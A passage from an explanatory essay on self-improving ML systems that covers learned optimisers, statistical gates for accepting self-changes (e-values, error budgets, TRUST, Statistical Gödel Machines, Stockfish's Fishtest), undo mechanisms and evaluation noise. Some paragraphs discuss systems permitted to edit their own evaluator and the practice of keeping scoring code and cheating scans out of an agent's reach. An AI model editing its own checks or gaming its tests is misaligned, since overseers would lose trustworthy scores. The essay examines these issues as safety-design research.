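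VeLO did worse on tasks further from its training experience. Metz and colleagues found that it fell behind hand-designed optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse after the same number of steps than an untuned optimiser that used a quarter as many examples per step. VeLO had been trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps, and its results deteriorated as runs approached and passed that length. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still instead of walking.

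*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test of VeLO on four larger tasks from a standard benchmark, against five hand-designed optimisers with default settings. VeLO was not consistently better. On a scale where 1 means always fastest to reach a target training loss, it scored 0.19 and Adam scored 1.00. VeLO did have the highest score for reaching targets on held-out data within a time limit, 0.71 against 0.49 for the best competitor, though Rezk and colleagues think this was partly because it trained less thoroughly and so overfitted less. The step count that VeLO must be given also needed tuning. On one task it reached the training target only when given the full number of steps, and on another only when given 75% of that number.

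The two sets of results are compatible. The 83 tasks resembled those on which VeLO had trained, and the benchmark's tasks resembled them less.

### Cheaper rules with more human design

Work since 2025 has greatly reduced the compute needed to train learned optimisers. *Celo* (2025) describes a rule that beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimisers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks after 24 hours of training on one graphics processor. But its learned schedule for varying the step size during training didn't carry over to large models.

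Its successor, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), leaves the step size to the user. The researchers trained the rule for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying 8×8-pixel images. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the networks it had been trained on. Training stayed stable, and the rule beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. On a smaller language model, it reached about the same loss as Muon, a hand-designed optimiser from 2024 (3.3559 against 3.3564).

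Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole and adjusts the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Celo2 includes the same adjustment and uses Adam for the parameters that don't form a matrix. In the comparison with Muon, the two methods differed only in the input to the adjustment, which is a running average of gradients in Muon and the output of a small learned network in Celo2. So people designed most of Celo2, and replacing the running average with the learned network made almost no difference to the final loss.

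Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, worked on the failure on long runs. They point out that the outer loop normally starts every inner run from a fresh model, so it spends much of its computing time on early steps that the rule already handles well. Their method saves the model at the point where an earlier run reached its lowest loss, and starts 80% of new runs from there. This alone made training unstable, so the rule first learns to imitate a hand-designed optimiser. The outer loop minimises

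(1 − α) × difference from the expert's step + α × the model's loss,

where α rises from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The rule can therefore end up better than the expert.

An improved Celo2, trained for less than seven GPU-hours, beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters it still beat the original Celo2 and AdamW, but lost to Muon. Huang and colleagues write that their learned optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They believe training on larger tasks would help, but didn't have the computing power to try.

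### Searching for new rules

The outer loop can also search for a learning rule written as a short program, which people can read. In 2020 Esteban Real and other Google researchers published AutoML-Zero, which evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. The search rediscovered linear models, then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then refinements such as averaging the weights over time. On a simple image task, its best algorithm got about 84% right, against about 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. This was impressive, though most of what the search found was already known.

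Lion, an optimiser that Xiangning Chen and others at Google published in 2023, came from a search that started with AdamW. The search scored candidates on small tasks, and the team tested the promising ones on larger tasks to remove those that didn't transfer. They then simplified the winner by hand. Its rule fits on one line:

new w = w − η × (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw),

where g is the gradient, m is a running average of earlier gradients and λ is a small number that pulls the weight towards zero. Because only the sign counts, apart from that pull every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion needs one running average per weight where Adam needs two, which saves memory. It raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and reduced the computation for one kind of pre-training by up to five times. On language models it was about as good as Adam or slightly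 better. The gains were larger when each step used many examples, and some were too small to be statistically significant.

In reinforcement learning, a learning rule must also specify what the agent should predict. Human-designed rules usually have it estimate its future reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic concepts. Five years later, many of the same researchers published a rule in *Nature* that relies partly on predictions nobody had defined in advance. In this rule, a network takes in an agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and produces targets for the agent's actions and predictions. The agent then updates to match those targets. The outer loop adjusts the network so that a population of agents, in many different environments, collects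 more reward.

Disco57, which the team developed on 57 Atari video games, scored 13.86 on them, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. It was higher than the score of any rule designed by people, but the outer loop had tuned Disco57 on these same games. Its good results on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack are better evidence, because the search had not used them. A second version, Disco103, which the team developed on a more varied set of 103 environments, was stronger still. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) report in *disco rl*, the project's web page, that the undefined predictions came to anticipate useful things, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions.

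### Optimisers that train themselves

In all this work, people designed the outer loop. Some researchers have tried to remove that dependence by making the learned rule train itself.

In 2021 Luke Metz and several colleagues started with a population of learned optimisers with random weights and used no hand-designed optimiser to train them. The optimisers trained one another, and copies of the better ones periodically replaced the worse ones. Progress was slow at first but sped up as the optimisers became better at training one another. The team described this as a positive feedback loop, and it is the clearest example of compounding in this field. However, people still designed the method for estimating gradients, the set of tasks and the rule for replacing weak optimisers.

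Another approach is to put the learning rule inside the model. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed neural networks that modify their own weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but note that its generality makes the learning rules very hard to train. Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and others built a modern version in 2022. Its weight matrix takes an input and produces an answer, a change to the same matrix, and a value that sets the size of that change, so each change also affects how the matrix changes later. The network was competitive with other methods at classifying images from a few examples and at playing simple games. But ordinary gradient-based training set its starting weights, so it learned how to modify itself through a standard algorithm.

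Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber went further the same year. Their networks modified themselves with no separate training procedure, while the system gave more computing time to those that performed better. The networks learned to solve some simple control problems. People had still written one fixed rule, which divided up the computing time.

### The endless levels of improvers

If a better learning rule produces better models, a better way of finding rules should produce better rules, and so on. Zhang and colleagues call this an "infinite regress". The rule f needs an outer loop to set φ. The outer loop has its own rule, whose step size and other settings need a third loop to tune them. However many levels there are, somebody has to design the top one. Andrychowicz and colleagues used Adam at the top level in 2016, and Huang and colleagues used AdamW in 2026.

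A fixed outer loop may matter less than it seems, because it doesn't have to limit what the inner rule can become. Biological evolution works by much the same process as it did a billion years ago, yet it has produced brains that learn in ways evolution doesn't. AutoML-Zero's simple search could, in principle, reach any algorithm that its operations can express. The outer loop does fix the speed of the search and the standard for judging results.

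Computation is a more practical problem, because the amount needed multiplies from one level to the next. If finding a good rule takes 10,000 training runs, comparing 100 ways of finding rules takes a million. VeLO used between 10,000 and 40,000 tasks for each update to φ. Researchers reduce the computation by using tiny models and short runs, but rules learned only under those conditions tend to fail on large models and long runs.

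The usual reply is that a rule needs to be found only once, and anyone can then use it without repeating the search. Rezk and colleagues accept this but point out that the rule must do well on new tasks, because the search has already solved the old ones. The amount of reuse needed also depends on how much computation the search took. If VeLO had saved 5% of the computation in every run that used it, it would have needed 80,000 TPU-months of use to save as much as its training took. With the same saving, Celo2 would need 90 GPU-hours of use to make up for its 4.5 GPU-hours of training. The computation needed for the search is therefore no longer a strong objection to learned optimisers, but it is unclear whether they save any on the largest models.

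Reusing a better optimiser also isn't enough to make improvements compound. Suppose a new optimiser makes all training 20% faster. Everyone benefits, including researchers looking for the next optimiser, but the improvement happens only once. For gains to compound, each new optimiser would have to make the search for its successor more productive, and a rule that is good at training image classifiers isn't necessarily good at training optimisers. Metz and colleagues produced compounding gains in 2021, but from random starting points, where there was a lot of room to improve. Nobody has shown the same effect with rules already as good as the best hand-designed ones.

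### What large training runs use

No leading developer has publicly described a large training run in which a learned optimiser replaced a hand-designed one. Moudgil and colleagues note the "limited practical adoption" of learned optimisers, and Huang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hand-designed optimisers "remain the dominant choice in practice". Developers that have moved away from Adam have mostly chosen another hand-designed optimiser. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters.

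Lion is the machine-made training rule that has come closest to use in the largest models. Google used it in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements, and MosaicML used it in 2023 to train MPT-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of the time had. A developer can check Lion's one-line formula and run it with very little computation, whereas a learned optimiser is a neural network whose behaviour people can judge only by testing it. A learned optimiser might save a few per cent of the cost of a training run, but if it fails halfway through a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the developer may lose much of that money. The leading companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so one of them may already use a machine-made rule.

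## What can a statistical test guarantee in place of a proof?

A developer can judge a learned optimiser only by testing it, like most changes that a system makes to itself. Testing never proves that a change is useful, but it can limit the chance of adopting a useless one. Limiting that chance is harder over a long run of changes than for a single change, because each test gives a useless change another opportunity to pass by luck.

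### Forty useless changes

Suppose the coding agent with 60 test tasks tries one change in each of forty rounds, and none of them affects its true score. Slightly less than half of such changes will still raise the measured score by chance, so a greedy gate will adopt about 15 to 20 of them. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) found a similar pattern in small language models that revised their own instructions. When there was no large improvement to find, the greedy gate adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

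A more careful gate might demand enough evidence that a useless change passes only 5% of the time, which is the usual standard in science. For one change that is reasonable. Over forty useless changes, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

and the average run has two. After a hundred such changes the chance is above 99%. A researcher who tries a hundred hypotheses on the same data and publishes whatever looks significant has the same problem.

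### Sharing out the error

An error budget sets a total chance of false acceptance for the whole run and divides it among the tests. If designers want a total of at most 5% and know that there will be forty tests, each test can have an error level of 0.05/40, or 0.00125. A loop with no planned end needs levels that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay below 5% forever. One schedule that does this gives test number k the level

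α(k) = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The loop runs the kth test at significance level 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and about 0.00003 for the fortieth. The sum of the levels stays below 0.05 because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all but the first and last terms cancel. After forty tests, the sum is 0.0488.

Each test uses up its share of the error budget, even if the system rejects the change. If the loop crashes and restarts its test count from one, it uses the same budget a second time, and the 5% error limit no longer holds.

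### Betting against "no improvement"

The gate also needs a test that can work at such levels without wasting evaluations. Many recent gates use e-values, which are easiest to understand as a gambler's winnings.

The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores any task that both solve or both fail. On each remaining task exactly one version succeeds, and if the change is useless, the new version is no more likely to win than the old one. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of their current money on the new version each time, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The money at any point is the e-value. If the change is useless, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's average wealth can't rise above 1.

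The gate accepts the change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. To see why this works, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and that with a useless change this happens with probability p. The average final wealth is then at least 20p. But it can't be more than 1, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality.

The argument holds however many tasks the gambler planned to bet on, so the evaluator can look at the result after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or continue if it is still unclear. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this because its error level holds for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each task and stops at the first significant result will accept far more than 5% of useless changes.

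The agent's new editing tool solved 33 tasks where the old one solved 30. The gambler ends with 3.4 units if the new tool gained three tasks and lost none, but with 0.34 if it gained eleven and lost eight. Neither is close to 20, although the greedy gate would have installed the tool in both cases. Eight gains in a row would be enough to pass 20.

With the shrinking schedule, the first test requires a wealth of 40, which takes ten straight successes, and the fortieth requires 32,800, which takes 26. Betting too much can also make the gate miss a real improvement. If the new version wins 54% of the decisive tasks, a gambler who always stakes a fifth of the money loses in the long run because the stake is too large for such a small advantage, so the gate would usually reject the new version.

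PACE applies the betting test to each candidate at the 5% level, but doesn't limit the error rate over the whole run. Each useless candidate has up to a 5% chance of being accepted, so false acceptances can accumulate. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds and found it so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement available.

### A guarantee for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines a test of this kind with an error budget. The system keeps the Gödel machine's rule that every change needs a justification, but replaces the proof with a statistical certificate.

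Their main theorem has two premises. Whatever has happened earlier in the run, test k accepts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent with probability at most α(k). And the levels α(1), α(2) and so on add up to at most δ, the error budget. It follows that

P(at least one false acceptance, ever) ≤ δ.

The proof starts from the first premise, that each test has at most an α(k) chance of a false acceptance. The chance of at least one false acceptance in the whole run is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, so the bound holds even though each proposal depends on earlier results. It also holds for any mixture of good and bad candidates.

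If every acceptance is a real improvement and every rejection leaves the system unchanged, the true score can't fall. So with a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls during the run. The mathematics is standard, as Wu and colleagues say. Their contribution is to spell out what a self-improving system must do for the mathematics to apply.

### Three conditions

The condition "whatever has happened earlier in the run" is hard to satisfy. It requires either fresh evidence for each candidate or a test that corrects for reused evidence. To get fresh evidence, the system has to settle on the candidate before choosing the test tasks. If the proposer has already seen those tasks, the new version may beat the old one on them for reasons that won't carry over to other tasks, and without a correction the test's guarantee no longer holds.

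The objective must also stay the same, with one scoring rule and one population of tasks. If users start to bring different projects, the old certificates don't apply to the new work. The certificate must also match what the system installs. Testing one trained network on new pictures gives evidence about that network, but not about whether the training recipe would produce an equally good network if run again with different random numbers.

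Finally, the system must not be able to edit its evaluator. Wu and colleagues put the scoring code, the confirmation data, the test and the budget record in a protected layer. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* does something similar for practical reasons, letting the agent rewrite its scaffold but not the sandbox it runs in, the check that limits which files it may edit, or the scan for cheating. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) is less strict. It lets the system edit its local evaluator when the evaluator's results differ from those in the real world, under separate rules from other edits. Under the theorem, each such edit would need its own justification, since certificates from the old evaluator don't cover the new one.

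Two other designs address gaps around the theorem. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds a whole agent, called SEA, around betting tests and a fixed error budget. According to Wu and colleagues, however, its safety is unproved when its own changes alter the data it meets. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a design also known as Safe Harness. They derive a condition for reliable adoption and conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit performance.

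### Using the same tasks again

Fresh tasks are often the scarcest resource. A team with 200 good programming tasks can't set aside new ones for each of forty tests, so it reuses them, which can make the results misleading even if nobody trains on the tasks.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in a 2015 paper on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. A competitor submits 400 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and receives a score for each set. The competitor keeps the sets that scored above 50%, about half of them, and answers each question by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 64% on this test, but on new questions they will still be right only about half the time. The method works because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and the vote combines that information.

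Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the best one so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. A competitor can then learn something only by making real progress or by being very lucky. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so it is only slightly larger after a thousand submissions than after a hundred.

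Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and other researchers published the reusable holdout in *Science* in the same year. The analyst may examine a training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, it returns the training-set answer, so the analyst learns nothing new about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. In a simulation with random labels, where no classifier can be right more than half the time, repeatedly reusing an ordinary held-out set gave an accuracy of about 63%. The reusable holdout correctly gave about 50%.

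Both methods suggest that a gate should reveal as little as possible to the proposer about the confirmation tasks, perhaps only whether it accepted the change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the diagnosing model reads the logs and hidden tests of failed tasks. This allows better proposals, but those tasks then lose their value as evidence.

Wu and colleagues reuse data differently, drawing a new random sample from a large fixed pool once each candidate is final. The theorem then holds even if some items appear more than once, but it covers only the score on that pool. A proposer that learns the pool's peculiarities may improve its score there without improving elsewhere.

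### Limiting the share of bad changes

A rule against even one false acceptance is severe, since a system's owners will probably be satisfied if it makes fifty good changes and one slightly bad one. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) therefore use a gate called TRUST to limit the expected proportion of bad changes among those accepted. They call this expected proportion the false evolution rate. Statisticians have used the same idea since the 1990s to search through thousands of hypotheses at once.

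In TRUST, each round spends part of a budget q, and the error level for that round is

level = budget spent × (number of changes accepted so far + 1),

up to a cap. With a budget of 0.30 divided equally over 30 rounds, each round spends 0.01. The first test has a level of 1%. After four acceptances the same spending buys a level of 5%, and after nine it buys 10%. Success therefore makes later tests easier to pass, whereas the schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)] makes them harder regardless of what has happened.

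To see why the limit holds, suppose the system has accepted R changes and now accepts a bad one. The final number of accepted changes is at least R + 1, so this change adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final proportion. The chance of accepting it was at most the level for the round, so its expected contribution is at most that level divided by R + 1. By the formula above, this equals the budget spent in that round, and the spending over all rounds adds up to at most q. A language model's opinion of each candidate affects how the gate divides the budget, but can't increase the total budget.

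TRUST also relaxes the meaning of "bad", counting a change as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least a set margin, which was ten percentage points in the main experiments. It tolerates smaller losses to have a better chance of accepting real improvements. The validation tasks come from a pool of 200 that the system reuses, so the gate requires more evidence from tasks that are more likely to be repeats. The size of this correction is an assumption about how much reuse inflates scores, and Gao and colleagues offer no method for estimating it from data.

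With these settings, the theorem guarantees that on average at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by ten points or more. This is a weak guarantee. For example, five changes that each lowered the score by eight points would lower it by forty in total, and none of them would count as bad.

Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon warned of this in 2021, in a study of medical software that learns from new data. Regulators often approve a new drug if it is not much worse than an existing one, and a series of such approvals can lead to a steady decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. In their simulations, software updates that passed simple approval rules regularly led to the same decline. The rules they proposed control the number or proportion of bad approvals and compare a new version with earlier approved ones as well as the latest. A loop that tolerates small losses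 could similarly limit decline by occasionally testing the incumbent against a much older version.

### What the gates did in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a problem where the true scores were known. The system was a routine that calculates the area under a curve by cutting it into strips, and the loop could change only the number of strips. The score was the share of 36 curves for which the answer was accurate to within 0.001. Each of the 2,000 runs started with 16 strips and had forty rounds. With screening alone, the loop adopted any candidate that did better on eight randomly chosen curves.

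| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test with an error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation clearly prevented false acceptances and raised the score by about two points, but it took almost nine times as many comparisons. The budget didn't improve on the plain 5% test here. When the required accuracy was 0.0001, screening alone made no false acceptances and finished with the same score as the other two, so the extra comparisons didn't help. Luck was probably less of a danger there because a worse setting hardly ever solved a curve that the better one missed.

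In a second set of simulations, the budget did reduce errors. With it, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the plain 5% test. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, since at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change even under the plain test. The budget also slowed progress. In one setting, the system accepted 5.03 useful changes per run instead of 5.36, and used 7,135 comparisons instead of 5,960.

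Late tests are the most likely to miss a real improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a modest improvement, one that wins 55% of its comparisons, when each test can use at most 512 comparisons. The chance was 28.7% at a significance level of 5%, but under the shrinking schedule it fell to 4.6% at the tenth test and 1.0% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test would reach only 4.0% at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues also prove that a system that runs forever with a fixed cap of this kind will at some point accept its last change. The number of evaluations needed to detect a small gain therefore matters as much as the choice of gate.

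The gate's trial on a real model was brief. An image classifier went through two rounds of further training at lower learning rates, and the gate checked each candidate on 25,000 random draws from a pool of almost 50,000 pictures. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws that the old model got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old model got right, so the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development pictures, but in the confirmation test it was right on 401 draws that the incumbent got wrong and wrong on 405 that the incumbent got right, so the gate rejected it. On pictures kept for a final check, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. Two decisions are too few to show how often such a gate would be wrong.

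Gao and colleagues ran a larger comparison with agents that edited their own scaffolds. They used the benchmarks HotpotQA (questions whose answers combine facts from several articles), DROP (questions about a text that often require arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems), each with two language models. In each of these six settings, they ran every gate five times, with 30 rounds per run and at most 40 validation tasks per round. The table shows the gain in percentage points on 300 held-out tasks.

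| Setting | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek model | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen model | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek model | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen model | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek model | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen model | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |

On average, 45.59% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted did not improve the held-out score, against 2.78% for TRUST and about 1% for PACE. In one typical mistake, the greedy gate accepted a change because the average score on 40 programming problems had risen from 60.5% to 64.5%. The score had risen on four problems, fallen on two and stayed the same on 34, and the change made results worse on the held-out problems.

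Yet the greedy gate finished highest in two of the six settings, and its average gain of 23.6 points was close to TRUST's 24.8. It accepted about half of the useful changes, while TRUST accepted about a seventh. Gao and colleagues had also planted weaknesses in the starting scaffold, so large improvements were available early, and a gate that accepts changes readily can find them quickly and make up for some mistakes. The greedy gate led in the early rounds and TRUST overtook it later. A mature system with few large improvements left would probably lose more from false acceptances than these agents did.

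The strictest gates accepted almost no changes. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine that cap the chance of any false acceptance during a run. Even with the cap at a generous 50%, one version accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes in 30 runs. This was largely because of the tests they used. Under the second version's formula, a candidate had to gain about 32 points on 40 tasks to pass even the first round. Wu and colleagues also describe a betting version that needs less evidence in many cases, but this comparison did not include it. The experiment shows that a strict cap is impractical with 40 tasks and an insensitive test, but it does not show how a strict cap would do with a more sensitive test.

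### Stockfish

The chess program Stockfish has used statistical gates for longer than any language-model agent has. Since 2013, its developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that has played billions of games. People write most of the changes, but the gate is largely automatic.

The new version plays the current one in a sequential probability ratio test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each batch of games, the system calculates how much more probable the results are if the change brings a small gain than if it brings none. In recent years the small gain has usually been two points on the Elo scale of chess strength, which raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 50.3%. The system accepts the change when the ratio reaches about 19 to 1 and rejects it when the ratio falls to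 about 1 to 19. This ratio behaves much like the gambler's wealth, so the system can stop as soon as it reaches either limit. Bad changes fail quickly, but a change with a tiny effect may take a hundred thousand games.

A change has to pass one test with fast games and another with slower ones. A change that has no effect passes each test at most about 5% of the time, and both at most about once in 400 attempts. Fishtest sets no limit on the total chance of error across the project, and some useless changes must have got through over the years. The developers also accept code simplifications that lose no more than a tiny amount of strength, which carries the danger that Feng and colleagues described. As a safeguard, they regularly play the current version against the last official release over tens of thousands of games.

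Stockfish has improved enormously through this kind of testing, but chess suits it unusually well. The rules determine every result, the objective never changes, and new games cost very little. A team testing a coding agent pays several dollars for each attempt at a task, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's costs show, and may have only a few hundred good tasks.

### What survives without the proof

A proof in a Gödel machine would deliver five things. A statistical gate keeps some of them in a weaker form.

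| With a proof | With a statistical gate and an error budget |
|---|---|
| Every accepted change is useful | Probably true for the whole run, but only for the score on a declared test |
| The comparison includes the cost of waiting and searching | Lost: the gate compares the candidate only with the incumbent |
| The comparison includes effects on later self-changes | Lost |
| The machine needs no repeated trials | Lost: every acceptance depends on them |
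| One utility function governs every change, even to the prover | Partly kept: one score governs the changes, but the evaluator is off limits |

The most serious loss is that a test of present scores doesn't account for later self-changes. In the earlier example, rewrite A raised earnings but deleted the searcher. A system using a statistical test would compare present scores, find strong evidence that A is better and install it. The evidence would be correct, but installing A would still be a mistake if the searcher was close to finding a much better rewrite.

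For the same reason, the gate can't guarantee a global optimum. It would have rejected the two lower-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. Designers can avoid part of this problem by letting the search explore freely in an archive and using the gate only to decide which version goes into service. The guarantee still protects users.

The gate's guarantee also doesn't hold if the tasks change. The designer of a Gödel machine could in principle write axioms that allow for change, but a test on last year's tasks provides no information about tasks that didn't exist yet.

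### Undoing a bad change

A statistical gate is sometimes wrong, so a system also needs a way to undo changes. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists rollback as an open need for self-changing scaffolds, along with held-out regression tests and release to a few users first. Undoing the latest changes in reverse order, as the success-story algorithm did, is fairly simple, but removing one old change while keeping the later ones is harder.

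Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EvoUndo* with a simulated agent scaffold. A language model wrote changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of them improved the scaffold. They then applied each change to scaffolds in many different starting states, ran its undo procedure, and checked whether everything was as before. The undo procedure failed this check for 197 of the 478 useful changes (41%). For example, a change might raise a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. An undo procedure that always restores 30 would be wrong wherever the limit was originally 45. The changed scaffold contains only the new value, so the procedure has to record the old one before the change.

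The 41% partly reflects which undo commands the model had. The basic set covered settings, prompts and tools, and could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes. A larger set that also covered files and network connections could reverse 191, and with it the model repaired 180 of them within four attempts.

Saving a copy of the affected parts beforehand worked better wherever it was possible. When later changes had touched other parts of the scaffold, saved copies allowed a clean removal in all 300 cases, compared with 243 for the model's procedures. When later changes had touched the same part, saved copies worked in only 159 of 300 cases and the model's procedures in 131. Sah and colleagues modelled only the scaffold, so their results don't cover anything the agent did to outside systems while the bad change was active, such as sending a message or deleting a customer's file.

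## Does noise in the evaluation put a ceiling on improvement?

A system can undo a bad change only if someone notices it was bad, and the evidence for that is another noisy score. This hardly matters early in a run, because the available improvements are large, but later improvements may be smaller than the measurement error.

### How much 33 against 30 is worth

If an agent solves each of 60 tasks with a probability of one half, its measured score has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or 6.5 percentage points. When two versions are compared, both scores contain this error, so if the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, or 9.1 points. The coding agent solved 33 tasks with its new editing tool and 30 without it. That lead of 5 points is about half the standard error of the difference. A tool with no effect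 would produce a lead of three tasks or more in about one comparison out of three.

To detect a real gain of size d, each version has to attempt

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

tasks. The 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a useless change to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a real gain of size d an 80% chance of acceptance. A 5-point gain (d = 0.05) takes about 1,240 tasks per version, and a 1-point gain takes about 31,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine's team paid about $350 for 60 tasks, so at that price testing one version would cost about $7,200 in the first case and $180,000 in the second.

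These figures assume that each version gets its own random draw of tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks removes part of the error, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The error from the agents' own randomness remains.

### Ten identical runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when nothing changes between runs. They combined three language models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

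One of the sampling settings was a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most likely next token and should give the same output every time. The scores still varied about as much as before, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests slightly alter the calculation, and these small differences grow as the run continues. In one task, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

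The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points on 500 tasks. On 60 similar tasks it would be about 4.3 points, and the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 6 points. A 5-point lead would therefore be smaller than one standard error, even if both versions attempted the same 60 tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine full runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36, which is 18,000 attempts per version. Repeated runs don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the behaviour of outside services and the design of the scoring function as further sources of variation, and notes that published results often come from a single trial.

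### When a greedy loop goes backwards

A simple model shows what such noise does to a loop. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the true gains of the proposed changes follow a normal distribution with a mean m of −1 point and a standard deviation s of 2 points. Most changes do slight harm, and about three in ten help. The evaluator adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of t = √(s² + σ²). A greedy gate's average progress per proposal is

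m × Φ(m/t) + (s²/t) × φ(m/t),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

Φ(m/t) is the share of proposals that the gate accepts. The first term is the harm from accepting that share at random, and the second is the benefit of choosing by score. Without noise, the gate accepts 31% of proposals and the system gains 0.40 points per proposal. As the noise grows, the gate accepts more proposals and selects them less accurately. The average gain falls to zero when σ is about 3.3 points. With 60 tasks, σ is 9.1 points, so the gate accepts 46% of proposals and the system loses 0.29 points per proposal, even though every accepted change appeared to be an improvement.

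Noise reverses progress here only because the average proposal is harmful. If proposals were neutral on average, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits roughly were, the same noise would cut the gain from 0.80 to 0.17 points per proposal but never make it negative. Large improvements also help. With s at 10 points, the greedy gate would gain about 2.5 points per proposal despite the noise, which fits its good results on Gao and colleagues' agents.

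The designers can test more or demand a larger lead. In this model, a candidate with a measured gain of x has an expected true gain of

(s²x + σ²m) / (s² + σ²).

For the editing tool, with x = 5 and σ = 9.1, the expected true gain is −0.7 points, so the best decision is to reject the tool. The expected true gain is positive only when x exceeds −mσ²/s². The table shows the effect of using that threshold.

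| Tasks per version | Noise σ (points) | Progress with the greedy gate | Best threshold (points) | Progress with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9.1 | −0.29 | 20.7 | +0.001 |
| 460 | 3.3 | 0.00 | 2.7 | +0.09 |
| 1,240 | 2.0 | +0.17 | 1.0 | +0.20 |
| 31,000 | 0.4 | +0.38 | 0.04 | +0.38 |

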